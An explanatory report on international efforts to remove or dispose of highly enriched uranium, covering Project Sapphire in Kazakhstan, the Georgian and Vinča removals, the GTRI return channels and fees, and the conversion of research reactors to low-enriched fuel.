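The plan had been to send all the uranium to the airport in a single convoy, so that bandits would have no warning. But only one C-5 landed on 19 November, so officials split the load and kept half at the plant. Kazakh forces closed the roads and escorted the first trucks through the night over 18 miles of black ice. Weber said later that he could not imagine having to tell Washington that a truck had slid into the Irtysh river. Bogue recalled that one car in the convoy did leave the road, but it had no uranium in it.

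At the airport, workers blew the snow off the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. The aircraft flew nonstop to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware, and Department of Energy trucks took the drums to Oak Ridge.

Later accounts disagree about several of these facts. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives a weight of 581 kg and a single date, 21 November. The after-action report is the best source on the operation because members of the team compiled it at the time, but it is inconsistent about the aircraft.

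| | After-action report | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 31 | 32 (Tirpak) |
| Aircraft that left | Two in the summary, three in the day-by-day account | Two (National Security Archive), three (RFE/RL) |
| Departure | 20 and 21 November | 18 November (RFE/RL), 21 November (Nuclear Threat Initiative) |
| Refuellings in the air | Three | Five (Tirpak) |
| Amount | About 2,200 kg of material containing about 600 kg of uranium-235 | About 600 kg of HEU (U.S. Department of Defense), 581 kg of HEU (Nuclear Threat Initiative), 558 kg of uranium-235 (Laumulin) |

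One C-5 left on 20 November with half the uranium, and according to the day-by-day account, two more left on the 21st. The summary lists two C-5s in total, perhaps because one of the planes on the 21st carried only equipment.

The reported weights differ partly because some are for HEU and others are for uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, 600 kg of HEU contains about 540 kg of uranium-235, while 600 kg of uranium-235 would mean about 670 kg of HEU. Every version amounts to more than 20 weapons by the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, but the lowest and highest differ by about 75 kg of uranium-235, enough for three weapons. None of these accounts reports a loss. Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* says the Americans took away more HEU than the plant had on its books, but an inventory that understated the stock could equally have concealed a theft.

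### Blending it down in Virginia

On the day the trucks reached Oak Ridge, Perry declared the uranium "forever out of the reach" of black marketeers and terrorists. It was much safer but still weapons-grade. In its *Finding of No Significant Impact for the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1995), the U.S. Department of Energy considered leaving it in storage and rejected the idea because the uranium would remain usable in weapons. The department also wanted to show other former Soviet republics that the United States had not taken the material for its own arsenal. For the same reason, it put the uranium under IAEA safeguards so that foreign inspectors could track it.

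The plan was to mix the HEU with about 24 tonnes of low-enriched uranium oxide to produce about 43 tonnes of uranyl nitrate, a compound that a manufacturer could turn into fuel for power stations. The department could instead have diluted the uranium to below 1% and thrown it away, but it would have had to handle about five times as much material and would have had nothing to sell.

Y-12, the receiving site, inherited Ulba's poor records. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US weapons plants, watched the uranium arrive and leave. Andrews (1995), in *Staff Observations of Department of Energy (DOE) and Lockheed Martin Energy Systems' Support of Project Sapphire*, reported that Y-12 had handled the material safely but without knowing exactly what it contained. The site had planned about 850 tests on a sample of 130 cans but never carried them out.

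The last shipment left for a commercial plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, in October 1995. Blending seems to have started much later. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0085* (2002) lists letters and faxes about IAEA inspections at the plant, including one from September 1996 about the area that "will be performing" the work and others about inspections the following December and January. The list does not name Kazakhstan, but it suggests that the uranium stayed weapons-usable, and dependent on American guards for its safety, for about two years after it left Ulba.

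### What Kazakhstan received

Perry refused to give details of the compensation, and estimates vary widely. Laumulin put the deal at $15 million to $30 million. A Pentagon source told Time's *Arms Control* that it was about $100 million in cash and other aid. According to the Manassas Journal Messenger, which interviewed Starr, the United States paid the market value of the uranium, a sum that Kazakhstan asked it to keep secret, and added a $20 million aid package. It added the aid because a Kazakh official complained that payment at market value only gave him the worth of what he already had.

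Starr's version is the most credible, since he ran the operation and separates the two payments. The $100 million figure may come from confusion with a larger programme, because Laumulin cites Russian experts who put American disarmament aid to Kazakhstan at almost exactly that amount. The operation itself cost $7 million according to *Time*, and Perry said the airlift accounted for about $3 million.

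Much of the help came in kind. Kassenova lists support for medical facilities at Ulba and around the Semipalatinsk test site, as well as patrol vehicles, computers and medical supplies for the National Nuclear Center. The Manassas Journal Messenger also reports patrol boats for the Caspian coast and a programme to find work for nuclear specialists.

Ulba also received equipment to protect and account for nuclear material, because the plant would continue nuclear work after the HEU was gone. Project Sapphire therefore paid for some protection in place as well as for removal.

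### Georgia, 1998: locks first, then an airlift

In Georgia, the United States tried protecting reactor fuel in place before removing it. The Institute of Physics outside Tbilisi had a Soviet-designed research reactor that ran from 1959 to 1988. RFE/RL reported in 1998 that the reactor stood virtually unguarded during the civil war of the early 1990s. The Department of Energy upgraded security there in 1996, and two years later American aircraft flew the fuel out.

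Carnegie Endowment's *Tbilisi* (1998) reports that the fuel was still a concern after the upgrade because the region's politics remained volatile and Iran was close by. A British minister told Parliament that British and American experts had found the fuel "inadequately protected" (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Transfer of HEU from Georgia to UK*, 1998). Nobody is known to have tested the new equipment, so the case does not prove that the upgrade had failed, but it does show that two governments did not trust it to protect the fuel in an unstable country.

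The operation, called Auburn Endeavor, involved far less material than Sapphire. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Helps Secure Georgian Nuclear Materials* (1998) lists 4.3 kg of HEU and 0.8 kg of spent fuel. In their insider account, *Multilateral Nonproliferation Cooperation*, Shelton, Viebrock and colleagues (1998) note that a little of the fresh fuel was LEU. Even if all the fresh fuel had been weapons-grade, it would have been less than a fifth of the IAEA's figure for one weapon.

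The team split the fresh fuel into lots of no more than 350 grams of uranium-235, to rule out a chain reaction. They weighed each lot, measured its gamma rays to check the enrichment against what Georgia had declared, and sealed the fuel into 16 packages. The job took five days. The spent fuel was too radioactive to handle, so a second crew worked by remote control to lower a shielded container into the reactor's storage pool, load the fuel, and transfer it to a heavy transport cask outside the building.

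No reliable road or railway ran through western Georgia, so one C-5 flew the nuclear material to Scotland and a second aircraft carried the equipment. Trucks took the fuel from the airfield to the Dounreay nuclear complex. The *New York Times* broke the story on 21 April, before the operation had ended and three days before the White House announced that it was complete. By contrast, the preparations for Sapphire had stayed secret for more than a year.

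Britain could use most of the uranium to make medical isotopes. The spent fuel was harder to accept, because British policy was to return the waste from reprocessing foreign fuel to the country it came from, and Georgia had nowhere to store it. The government made a one-off exception and kept about two drums of waste at a site that already had 14,000 drums.

Georgia reportedly received $125,000, and transport cost the United States about $2 million, or roughly $400,000 per kilogram, compared with about $5,000 per kilogram for the Sapphire airlift. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that the cost of a removal depends much more on mounting the operation than on the weight of the cargo.

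### Shared conditions and Kazakh peculiarities

In both countries the holder asked for help and no longer needed the uranium. The submarine programme had ended and the Georgian reactor had shut down, so nobody had to find replacement fuel or persuade scientists to give up their work. Most of the material was fresh, and a team could pack it within weeks. A secure site abroad was willing to take it, the US Air Force could carry it, and local forces guarded the route.

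Other conditions were specific to Kazakhstan. Decades of Soviet nuclear tests had turned the public against anything nuclear, and over a million people had signed petitions for a test ban. The government wanted Western companies to develop its oil and knew they would stay away if it kept nuclear weapons. Russia might have claimed the uranium or closed its airspace, but it did neither. The National Interest article, by officials who worked on Sapphire, warns that many of these conditions may not recur in other countries of concern.

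Perry told reporters that the situation was "probably one of a kind". The method worked again in Georgia less than four years later, but the degree of trust may have been unique. Serious negotiations over the aid package began only after the uranium had reached Tennessee, when Kazakhstan no longer had anything to withhold.

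## Return to the supplier: how reactor fuel is repatriated

Yugoslavia had 48 kg of HEU at a run-down institute outside Belgrade. It was less trusting than Kazakhstan and wanted to agree the terms first. Meeting those terms took a year of negotiation and $5 million from a private foundation. Two years later, the United States had a standing programme for such removals, with rules about whose uranium it would take and who would pay.

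### Vinča and the private money

The Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences built its main reactor with Soviet help in 1959. The reactor first ran on uranium enriched to 2%, but in 1976 its operators switched to fuel enriched to 80%. They shut it down in 1984 over safety concerns, leaving a large stock of fresh fuel. *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) draws on interviews with many of the officials involved. One, from the IAEA, said that in the 1990s the director let underpaid staff clock in and then leave for second jobs. The guard force was small, and people who knew the site noticed no radiation detectors.

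The United States announced that the fuel was enough for two and a half bombs. As Bleek explains, that figure assumed a sophisticated design, and there was barely enough uranium for one of the simple bombs that terrorists would probably attempt. By the IAEA's measure, it was enough for about one and a half weapons. Stealing all of it would also have meant carrying more than 800 kg, because the uranium was in 5,046 small slugs made mostly of aluminium. Several American officials thought that the press had exaggerated the danger.

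U.S. officials had known about the fuel since about 1995. They did not want to bring it to the United States after the trouble Project Sapphire had caused them, or to ask Britain again after the political row over the Georgian fuel. That left Russia, the original supplier, which said it had no law allowing it to accept the material. No one wanted to give President Slobodan Milošević a bargaining chip either. He lost power in October 2000, and Serbian police arrested him the following April.

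Debra Cagan, a State Department official, started work on the removal that spring. She kept the team small and largely excluded the Department of Energy, which had been negotiating with Russia and the IAEA since 1999 about returning all Soviet-supplied fuel. Her colleagues argued that Vinča was too urgent to wait for a general agreement. The money came from the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which was created after Sapphire. The fund can, if necessary, spend money regardless of other laws, which was useful because Yugoslavia was still under American sanctions.

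The main difficulty was Vinča's spent fuel, about 2.4 tons of it. An IAEA official who heard Yugoslav scientists describe its condition called it "a horror story". The Yugoslavs cared more about this fuel than about the fresh HEU, and they used the HEU as leverage to get help with the spent fuel. State Department negotiators thought they had no authority to pay for spent fuel, because Congress had given them money to deal with weapons material. Other officials in the department later disputed this, saying that it could have paid.

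Cagan therefore turned to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a foundation that the media owner Ted Turner and former Senator Sam Nunn had started in January 2001. That July she asked it for $5 million and an answer within a week. According to the foundation's staff, Turner first asked, "Why can't the government pay for this?" Nunn explained, and Turner agreed.

NTI's money was fairly clearly decisive. In February 2002 American negotiators offered Yugoslavia $700,000 for the fresh fuel. They had orders not to discuss a package deal, and they left after two days without an agreement. Days later Laura Holgate of NTI came to Belgrade, promised the foundation's help with the spent fuel, and reached an agreement in principle. In the foundation's announcement, published the day after the removal, Nunn said the project would not have gone forward without NTI's help (NTI 2002). He had an obvious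 interest in saying so, but the failed talks support his claim.

The State Department did not want a private group bargaining over HEU, so the parties negotiated two roughly parallel agreements, one between the American and Yugoslav governments on the fresh fuel and one between NTI and Yugoslavia on the spent fuel. NTI had no experience of managing a nuclear clean-up, so it paid through the IAEA, which added about $2 million of its own. The negotiators finished the deal in July. The last American concession was to organise a donors' conference to cover the rest of the cost of dealing with the spent fuel.

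The $700,000 paid to Yugoslavia was roughly the market value of the uranium, but the fuel itself was practically worthless. The United States paid a Russian institute about $1.3 million to separate the uranium from the aluminium and dilute it. The contract described the payment to Yugoslavia as covering packing and removal, because American officials did not want other holders of highly enriched uranium to conclude that they could sell it.

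Packing the fuel took 20 hours over two days in August 2002. Early on 22 August, some 1,200 armed guards protected the drive to Belgrade airport, with snipers on rooftops and two decoy convoys on other routes. A cargo plane flew the fuel to Russia, and trucks took it to an institute at Dimitrovgrad, where the Department of Energy had already paid for better security.

The Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* puts the State Department's share of the cost at about $2 million, which matches the payments Bleek lists. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NTI covered most of a $3 million removal, but that is probably a mistake, because NTI's money was for the spent fuel.

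The spent fuel stayed for eight more years. It left for Russia in 2010 under a $25 million contract, to which Serbia pledged $11 million and the United States $7 million, according to NS Energy. The European Community and NTI gave another $16 million for work that included repackaging badly degraded canisters. The Yugoslavs had been right to hold out for a deal that included the spent fuel, because it cost roughly fifteen times as much to deal with as the problem that worried Washington.

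### One office for the whole job

A State Department official called Vinča "an excellent precedent" for 24 similar reactors in 16 countries. *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen*, in the Los Angeles Times, called for a "global cleanout" that would remove bomb material from as many sites as possible and then secure the rest properly. But the removal at Vinča had depended on one forceful official, a new foundation and a change of government, and nobody could count on having all three at each of the other 24 reactors.

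By the spring of 2004, the United States had also helped pay to return 47 kg of fresh fuel to Russia from Romania, Bulgaria and Libya. A different part of the Department of Energy, the office that cleans up old American weapons sites, handled fuel that the United States had supplied. In February 2004 the department's inspector general concluded that this office would probably recover only about half of the eligible HEU. He suggested that NNSA might manage the work better, and the Secretary of Energy agreed to move it there.

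GTRI, founded that May, put the American and Russian return programmes under the same management. Baine lists its other four parts: the reactor conversion programme, the project to secure the BN-350 fuel in Kazakhstan, and two programmes for radioactive sources, one at home and one abroad.

Returns to Russia then sped up. According to NNSA's *GTRI* (2008), there were four shipments in the two years before GTRI, including the one from Vinča, and 18 in the four years after, which carried more than 650 kg of HEU. One of the 18, from Rossendorf in the former East Germany, carried 268 kg, more than all the earlier shipments to Russia combined.

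The new office does not deserve all the credit for these returns. The United States and Russia signed the agreement that gave the returns a firm legal basis on 27 May 2004, one day after GTRI began, and Presidents Bush and Putin backed faster shipments at Bratislava in February 2005. Comparing the years before and after May 2004 therefore cannot separate the effect of reorganising offices in Washington from the effect of Russia's consent.

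GTRI also missed its early deadlines, which were to return all fresh Soviet-origin fuel by the end of 2005 and all spent fuel by the end of 2010. Baine quotes Bleek's complaint in 2005 that officials were going after "the low-hanging fruit". Shipments of fresh fuel continued until at least 2012, and spent fuel was still leaving Hungary in November 2013. Some of the delay was deliberate, because operators with no suitable LEU fuel for their reactor kept their fresh HEU, used it, and sent it back as spent fuel.

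### Three channels

GTRI had three channels for removing material, and the one that applied depended mainly on who had supplied the uranium.

The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) set out the policy for returning fuel to the United States. The policy covers common types of research reactor fuel and some material left over from making medical isotopes, if the uranium was enriched in the United States. It also includes LEU, because many operators had no other way to dispose of it. Without this provision, an operator who switched to LEU at Washington's request might have been left with the fuel.

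The department used its willingness to take LEU as leverage. According to the Department of Energy's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel*, it would accept no spent LEU from a reactor until all the spent HEU there had gone, except in special circumstances such as a safety problem. It would also take nothing from reactors that started up after the policy began. The programme was due to end in 2009, but by 2008 the closing date was 2019, according to Kakatkar's *NNSA Reports Progress in HEU Removal* (2008). NNSA later proposed to continue until May 2029, according to a Department of Energy list of environmental reviews.

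Fuel supplied by the Soviet Union goes back to Russia. In 2004, GAO counted 14 countries with Soviet-supplied HEU. The United States pays for these returns to reduce the risk of theft, and LEU is excluded because the United States sees little danger in it. In exchange, the operator must convert the reactor or shut it down.

NNSA calls material outside the other channels "gap" material. An October 2007 policy allows the United States to accept spent gap material if it threatens national security, terrorists could use it in a crude bomb, the risk of theft is high, and there is no other reasonable way to make it safe. The gap channel has also carried plutonium from Italy and Sweden and fresh HEU from France, Canada and Belgium.

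GAO lists every shipment from April 2009 to December 2013, the period of President Obama's effort to secure all vulnerable material. Adding them up by channel gives these amounts:

| Channel | Basis | Destination | Removed, 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-origin fuel | Decision of May 1996 | United States | About 64 kg |
| Soviet-origin fuel | US-Russian agreement of May 2004 | Russia | About 1,260 kg |
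| Gap material | Policy of October 2007 | United States | About 257 kg |

Four fifths of the material therefore went to Russia. The American programme's success in those years depended mostly on Russian law, railways and goodwill.

### The steps of one return

A return starts with the fuel's papers, which show who supplied the uranium, what type of fuel it is and whether a channel covers it. Experts then visit the reactor to check what is there. For Soviet-origin fuel, the IAEA led these visits with help from the Department of Energy. The parties then sign a contract. At Vinča, they signed the spent-fuel contract only when they had found the money for the whole job.

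The environmental review can take longer than every other step. In 1996 the United States did a single review for its own return program, covering the amount of fuel, the ports and the storage. Russia insisted on a separate review for each shipment of spent fuel. The US Department of Energy asked it to do a single review of all the remaining fuel, but by late 2004 Russia had not agreed. In March 2002 Uzbekistan signed an agreement to return its spent fuel, and more than two years later the Russian review was still unfinished. The fuel left in four shipments between January and April 2006.

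Fresh fuel can be flown in fairly simple containers, and a shipment to Russia generally cost about $400,000. Spent fuel needs a heavily shielded cask. In 2004 neither country had one that met IAEA standards for air transport, so the spent fuel had to go by train. The department considered spending about $5.5 million on larger casks suitable for aircraft. It had also hoped to borrow casks from Germany, but the German government wanted to keep both the casks and the spent fuel inside them, partly because of doubts about Russian security. Russia estimated that moving and managing the Uzbek spent fuel would cost $5.7 million.

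In the United States, fresh HEU goes to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and spent fuel goes to government sites in South Carolina or Idaho. In Russia, the Dimitrovgrad institute was supposed to dilute what it received, but it had technical problems. In October 2004, more than two years after the convoy left Vinča, the Yugoslav uranium was still HEU. The institute could not process the Romanian fuel at all, so that fuel went to Novosibirsk. As with the Kazakh uranium in Tennessee, the material was under new guards long before anyone made it useless for weapons.

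As at Y-12, the returned material added little to the existing burden, because Russia already had at least 617,000 kg of HEU, according to an estimate that GAO cites. But this supports repatriation only if Russia guarded its own stock well, and the United States was still paying to improve security there.

### Why some holders pay and others do not

The American program charges countries according to their World Bank income category. In 1996 the Department of Energy set a fee of up to $4,500 per kilogram of HEU for high-income countries. For LEU, the limit was between $3,750 and $4,500 per kilogram, depending on where the fuel went. The department bears the full cost of preparing, shipping and managing fuel from all other countries.

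The department did this to get poorer holders to take part. An operator who cannot afford to ship spent fuel will probably leave it in the pool, where it gets easier to steal every year, and the United States would share the danger. Charging a fee would save the donor a little money but could prevent the removal. The department charged rich countries a price close to that of commercial reprocessing (chemical treatment that recovers the uranium) so that their operators would choose to send the fuel to America. It generally charged less for LEU to avoid penalising operators who had converted to it.

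From 1996 to 2004 the fees came to $97.3 million, or 84% of what the department spent on the programme. Japan and Germany paid about three fifths of the fees. But the spending figure does not include permanent disposal, which could cost much more.

National income is a crude measure of what a reactor operator can afford. In 2004 an Austrian university wanted to return its HEU but had no money for transport, and it did not qualify for help because Austria is a rich country. The department hoped to add the fuel to a shipment from Greece or Turkey. The last Austrian fuel on GAO's list, 1.2 kg, left in December 2012.

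GAO recommended in 2004 that the department consider lowering the fee for HEU and raising it for LEU, which would have made the fees better reflect the danger of each material. In January 2012 NNSA announced a three-phase fee increase for all future shipments of spent fuel from high-income countries, according to Justia's *National Nuclear Security Administration January 31, 2012* (2012).

In the Russian channel, by contrast, the United States or another third party pays the costs of returning HEU to Russia under the 2004 agreement. Russia would not fix a price for taking spent fuel, saying that its own costs might rise. An IAEA official told Bleek that the Americans wanted nonproliferation, the IAEA wanted safety, and the Russians wanted "mainly to make money". The Department of Energy said that the fees included no profit.

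### What the totals count

From April 2009 to December 2013, GTRI spent about $531 million to remove or dispose of 1,616 kg of HEU and plutonium, against a goal of 1,201 kg. Nearly all of the material, 1,581 kg, left the holder's country, and GTRI helped dilute the rest in Kazakhstan and Argentina. About two thirds was spent fuel.

GTRI had reported a much higher figure because it also counted 1,240 kg of HEU in Britain and 112 kg in Japan that it had confirmed were diluted. GAO refused to count either amount; including them would have raised the total to nearly 3,000 kg. Almost all of the British material was diluted in the 1980s and 1990s, before GTRI existed, and GTRI could not show when the Japanese material was diluted. GTRI had also spent nothing on either.

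Confirming a disposal has some value. If a supplier's records still list a tonne of HEU abroad that no longer exists, officials may waste time looking for it or fail to notice that a different tonne is missing. But confirmation doesn't reduce the danger from theft, because the uranium was already useless for weapons.

This matters for NNSA's May 2026 total of more than 7,350 kg, which also includes confirmed disposals. If the total includes the British and Japanese uranium, others handled nearly a fifth of it without GTRI's money. The IAEA counts more than 6,930 kg of HEU, which World Nuclear News describes just as broadly, as repatriated "or otherwise dispositioned". The two figures differ partly because NNSA's includes plutonium.

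The weight recorded for returned fuel depends on when it is measured. By 2004 the United States had taken back 914 kg of its own HEU, measured on arrival. The same fuel had weighed 1,159 kg before the reactors used it.

Another popular measure is the number of countries cleared of HEU. GTRI counts a country as cleared when less than 1 kg remains, so a cleared country may still have some HEU. The threshold is sensible for preventing theft, because 1 kg is a small fraction of what a bomb needs, and the IAEA puts such amounts in its least strict security category. By this count, GTRI cleared 11 countries and Taiwan during the Obama effort, which brought the total to 26 countries and Taiwan.

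The country count is also a poor measure of quantity. Poland sent back about 544 kg from its Maria reactor between 2009 and 2013, a third of everything removed, but it is not among the 11 countries because it still had more. Austria is on the list, though it sent back only 1.2 kg in that period. An office that wanted to look productive would do better to clear several countries with small stocks than to work on one with a large stock. There is no evidence that GTRI chose its shipments this way, and the Polish work suggests that it did not.

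### The American uranium that stayed abroad

In June 2013 GTRI finished its first inventory of the HEU that the United States had exported for civilian use. More than 13,000 kg was still abroad, about eight times what GTRI had removed or disposed of worldwide during the Obama administration's effort.

Of this, 3,526 kg was fresh, and nearly two thirds of that was at the eleven sites that no American security team had visited for at least 20 years. Another 4,605 kg was spent fuel that was ineligible for return to the United States, and 1,771 kg was spent fuel that the United States was willing to take back. GAO's public report, a shortened version of a classified one, does not break down the remaining 3,000 kg or so.

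The 1996 policy excluded much of the ineligible material by limiting the types of fuel the United States would accept. The inspector general found in 2004 that the programme left out 12,300 kg of exported HEU. The Department of Energy replied that taking more would require a new environmental study, including of how to store it. The limit had more to do with American storage and law than with how easily a thief could use the uranium.

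Some uranium that stays abroad is looked after. Belgium was sending spent HEU fuel to France for reprocessing, which dilutes the uranium, and in 2003 the Netherlands finished a store designed to hold spent fuel for 100 years. The United States supported both. But GTRI had not decided which of the remaining stocks were the most dangerous, and it had trouble removing those it had already ranked. By January 2015 it had removed 18 of the 29 stocks that were in its top category in August 2010. More than 1,000 kg was still at the other sites.

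NNSA planned to remove or dispose of another 1,029 kg, of all origins, from 2014 to 2019. Even if all of that had been American uranium, about 12,000 kg would have remained abroad. Removals have continued since then, including more than 30 kg from three Japanese sites in 2022, according to the American Nuclear Society. The 2013 inventory is out of date, but it is still the best public guide to how much American uranium remains abroad.

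### Venezuela: the fuel that fitted no channel

Venezuela's only research reactor, the RV-1 near Caracas, ran for about three decades until 1991 on fuel from the United States and Britain. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* reports that the United States took back 54 spent assemblies of its fuel in October 1998 and two more in November 1999.

That American fuel was LEU. GAO recorded the return of 39 kg of LEU and no HEU from Venezuela, and listed the country among those to which the United States had exported only LEU. The return programme removed this fuel but left the British fuel, which was enriched to just above the 20% threshold for HEU.

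The published accounts do not explain why the fuel stayed in Venezuela for so long, but the rules on which fuel could be returned may be part of the reason. The 1996 policy covered only uranium enriched in the United States, and no general policy covered other suppliers' spent fuel until 2007. By then the Venezuelan fuel would have been a weak candidate for removal, because its 13.5 kg of uranium, enriched to just over 20%, contained about 2.7 kg of uranium-235, roughly a tenth of the IAEA's figure for one weapon. Relations between Washington and Caracas were also poor for most of that time.

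In January 2026, the United States removed and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. The US energy secretary visited Caracas in February, and American experts inspected the reactor soon afterwards. NNSA (2026) reports that they and their Venezuelan colleagues removed the uranium less than six weeks after the inspection. The Venezuelan military guarded the cask on the 100-mile drive to Puerto Cabello. A British company supplied the ship, but the fuel went to South Carolina, so this was strictly a removal rather than a repatriation.

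NNSA says the job took months instead of the usual years. Packing and shipping the fuel had never been the obstacle. The reactor's operators had no use for the fuel for 35 years after the shutdown, and it had probably lost the radiation that deterred theft about ten years before the ship arrived. The technicians in South Carolina will turn it into fuel enriched to less than 20% for American reactors. Its enrichment is already close to 20%, so they will have to dilute it only slightly.

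## Conversion: ending the need for the material

Nobody needed the Venezuelan fuel any longer, but a working reactor uses up its fuel and needs more. If a donor ships out the HEU and changes nothing else, the operator has to close the reactor or order another batch. Converting the reactor to low-enriched uranium lets it keep running without more HEU.

Belgium's BR2 reactor still receives new highly enriched uranium. It produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, which hospitals need to diagnose heart disease and cancer, according to *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026). The United States supplies the uranium at 93% enrichment and approved the most recent export licence in May 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (2026). By then the United States had been taking back spent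 reactor fuel from abroad for 27 years.

Conversion lets a holder keep producing neutrons without bomb-usable fuel, much as a customer can use an AI model over a network without having its weights.

### Why the new fuel has to come first

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies divides a full conversion into three steps, which are developing an LEU fuel, changing the reactor over to it, and removing the fresh and spent HEU. The order is hard to change at a busy reactor because removing the HEU before the new fuel is ready would stop the reactor. The National Academies committee found that no other technology could supply similar neutrons for the same work.

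To change the fuel, engineers also have to calculate how the new core will behave and persuade a regulator that it is safe. At BR2 this has occupied more than a dozen specialists from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory over about ten years. The reactor runs seven times a year for 30 days at a time, and its operators can rearrange the core between runs to suit different users. The engineers therefore had to show that the new fuel would be safe in many arrangements.

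Some operators replace only a few fuel elements at a time, so HEU and LEU remain in the core together for years. The University of Michigan's reactor, which the American programme used as its demonstration, began converting in 1981 and took three years to finish. The spent HEU stayed on campus until October 1987. The National Academies committee concluded that the threat from that fuel had hardly changed for almost six years, although official statistics would have counted the reactor as converted from 1981.

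The United States has used its position as a supplier to push reactor operators to convert. It takes back spent fuel only from operators who commit to converting. A 1992 law, the Schumer Amendment, barred sales of American HEU to foreign reactors unless their operators promised to convert as soon as they could. By the early 1990s, American HEU exports had fallen from their late-1960s peak to a few tens of kilograms a year or less. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes the fall to the law, the new fuels and a drop in reactor construction, though the dates imply that much of it must have come before the law.

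### Fitting five times as much uranium into the same space

A reactor core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in a fixed space. LEU for research reactors is usually enriched to 19.75%, just under the legal limit, so most of the uranium in it is uranium-238, which takes up room and contributes little to the chain reaction.

Suppose that each cubic centimetre of the old fuel holds 1 gram of uranium enriched to 93%. It contains 0.93 grams of uranium-235. To get the same amount at 19.75% enrichment, the designers need:

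0.93 ÷ 0.1975 = 4.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre

The uranium-238 rises from 0.07 grams to about 3.8 grams. It absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep the reaction going, so the core needs extra uranium-235. If it needs 10% more, the fuel has to hold about 5.2 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

Most research reactor fuel consists of thin plates. Each plate has an inner layer, made of grains of a uranium compound mixed into aluminium, sealed inside more aluminium. Manufacturers can fill only about 55% of the inner layer with grains before the usual rolling process stops working. To fit more uranium into the plate, they need a compound with more uranium per unit of volume.

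Uranium aluminide fuels could not hold enough uranium. In the 1980s the American programme developed uranium silicide fuel, which raised the limit from 1.3 to 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Oak Ridge Research Reactor in Tennessee ran on a whole core of it in a 1987 test, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the fuel up to 4.8 grams, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Manufacturers could push silicide to about 6 grams, but a few powerful reactors needed 8 or more.

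Researchers therefore turned to alloys of uranium and molybdenum, a metal that makes the uranium more stable in a reactor. They first tried grains of the alloy in aluminium, but plates made this way failed in test reactors in 2006. The Americans then moved to a solid foil of the alloy alone, which can hold about 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre.

For each fuel, the table's third column gives the density of 93% enriched fuel that it could replace. The calculation matches the uranium-235 content and ignores the extra uranium-235 needed to offset the uranium-238.

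| LEU fuel | Most uranium, grams per cubic centimetre | 93% fuel it can match | Reactors it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminide | 1.3 | 0.3 | Very few |
| Silicide | 4.8 | 1.0 | Most ordinary research reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum grains in aluminium | 8 to 9 | 1.7 to 1.9 | Some high-performance reactors |
| Uranium-molybdenum foil | About 15 | About 3.2 | All the American high-performance reactors, and Germany's FRM II |

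Other designs needed their own fuels. For example, NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists a uranium-zirconium hydride fuel for TRIGA reactors, a common American type used for training.

The foil solves the density problem but is hard to make, because it requires manufacturing methods unlike those for any existing fuel. The National Academies committee found that the programme chose the alloy without seriously considering how to manufacture it, recycle the scrap or deal with the spent fuel. Fuel manufacturers were little involved in the early work. In 2009 the programme expected the foil to be qualified by 2011, meaning tested and documented well enough for regulators to accept it. The target later moved to 2022, and tests were still under way in 2026.

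### Ghana: a new core, then a flight to China

The whole process can be fairly simple at small reactors. China supplied training reactors of about 30 kilowatts to five countries, including Ghana and Nigeria. Each core contained about 1 kg of uranium enriched to roughly 90%. Ghana's reactor, near Accra, started up in 1994. Scientists used it to train students and to measure traces of elements in soil, food and minerals.

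The core was designed to last many years, so the operators kept no large store of fresh fuel and did not need regular deliveries. For the same reason, engineers had to replace the whole core at once instead of converting the reactor gradually.

In 2006 the IAEA began a joint study with countries that had these reactors. The new fuel was uranium dioxide, the dense ceramic that power stations use, enriched to about 13%. At that enrichment, matching the uranium-235 in the old core takes about seven times as much uranium. The old fuel was mostly aluminium, so the ceramic could fit that much uranium into rods of a similar size. Engineers raised the reactor's power slightly, to 34 kilowatts, to give users the same neutron intensity as before.

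Technicians lifted out the old core in August 2016 and stored it on site. They loaded the new one in July 2017, and an aircraft took the HEU to China the following month. Nigeria's reactor, at a university in the northern city of Zaria, went through the same process in late 2018. Removal was more urgent there because armed groups were active in the north.

Ghana's reactor was idle for about eleven months between cores. That is acceptable for a training reactor but not for one that supplies a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99. The material removed was about one twenty-fifth of the IAEA's planning figure for a weapon, so the direct reduction in the risk of theft was modest. The main gain was that Ghana no longer had any HEU to guard and its scientists still had a reactor. Without the offer of a new core, they would have had much less reason to give up the old one.

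### What the conversion counts include

GAO reported that 39 of the American programme's 105 target reactors had switched to LEU by July 2004. The total reached 111 in 2025, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025).

The two figures measure different things because the earlier programme counted only conversions, while GTRI and its successor also counted reactors that had shut down. The current total also includes factories that make medical isotopes. Of the 95 reactors on the list in 2017, 69 had converted and 26 had closed. The National Academies committee found that very few of the closures were related to reducing HEU. Most of the closed reactors were obsolete, had no remaining purpose or cost too much to run.

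A closure still ends a reactor's demand for HEU, so it is reasonable to record it, but it is poor evidence that a conversion programme works. Counting closures separately greatly changes the results of President Obama's four-year effort. According to GAO, the Department of Energy aimed to convert 34 foreign reactors and reported 23, for about $5 million, but GAO's list includes shutdowns. The National Academies' list for 2009 to 2013 has 14 shutdowns and only six actual conversions outside the United States, in Hungary, Japan, the Czech Republic, Poland, Kazakhstan and China. The two lists don't match exactly, but most of the 23 were probably closures.

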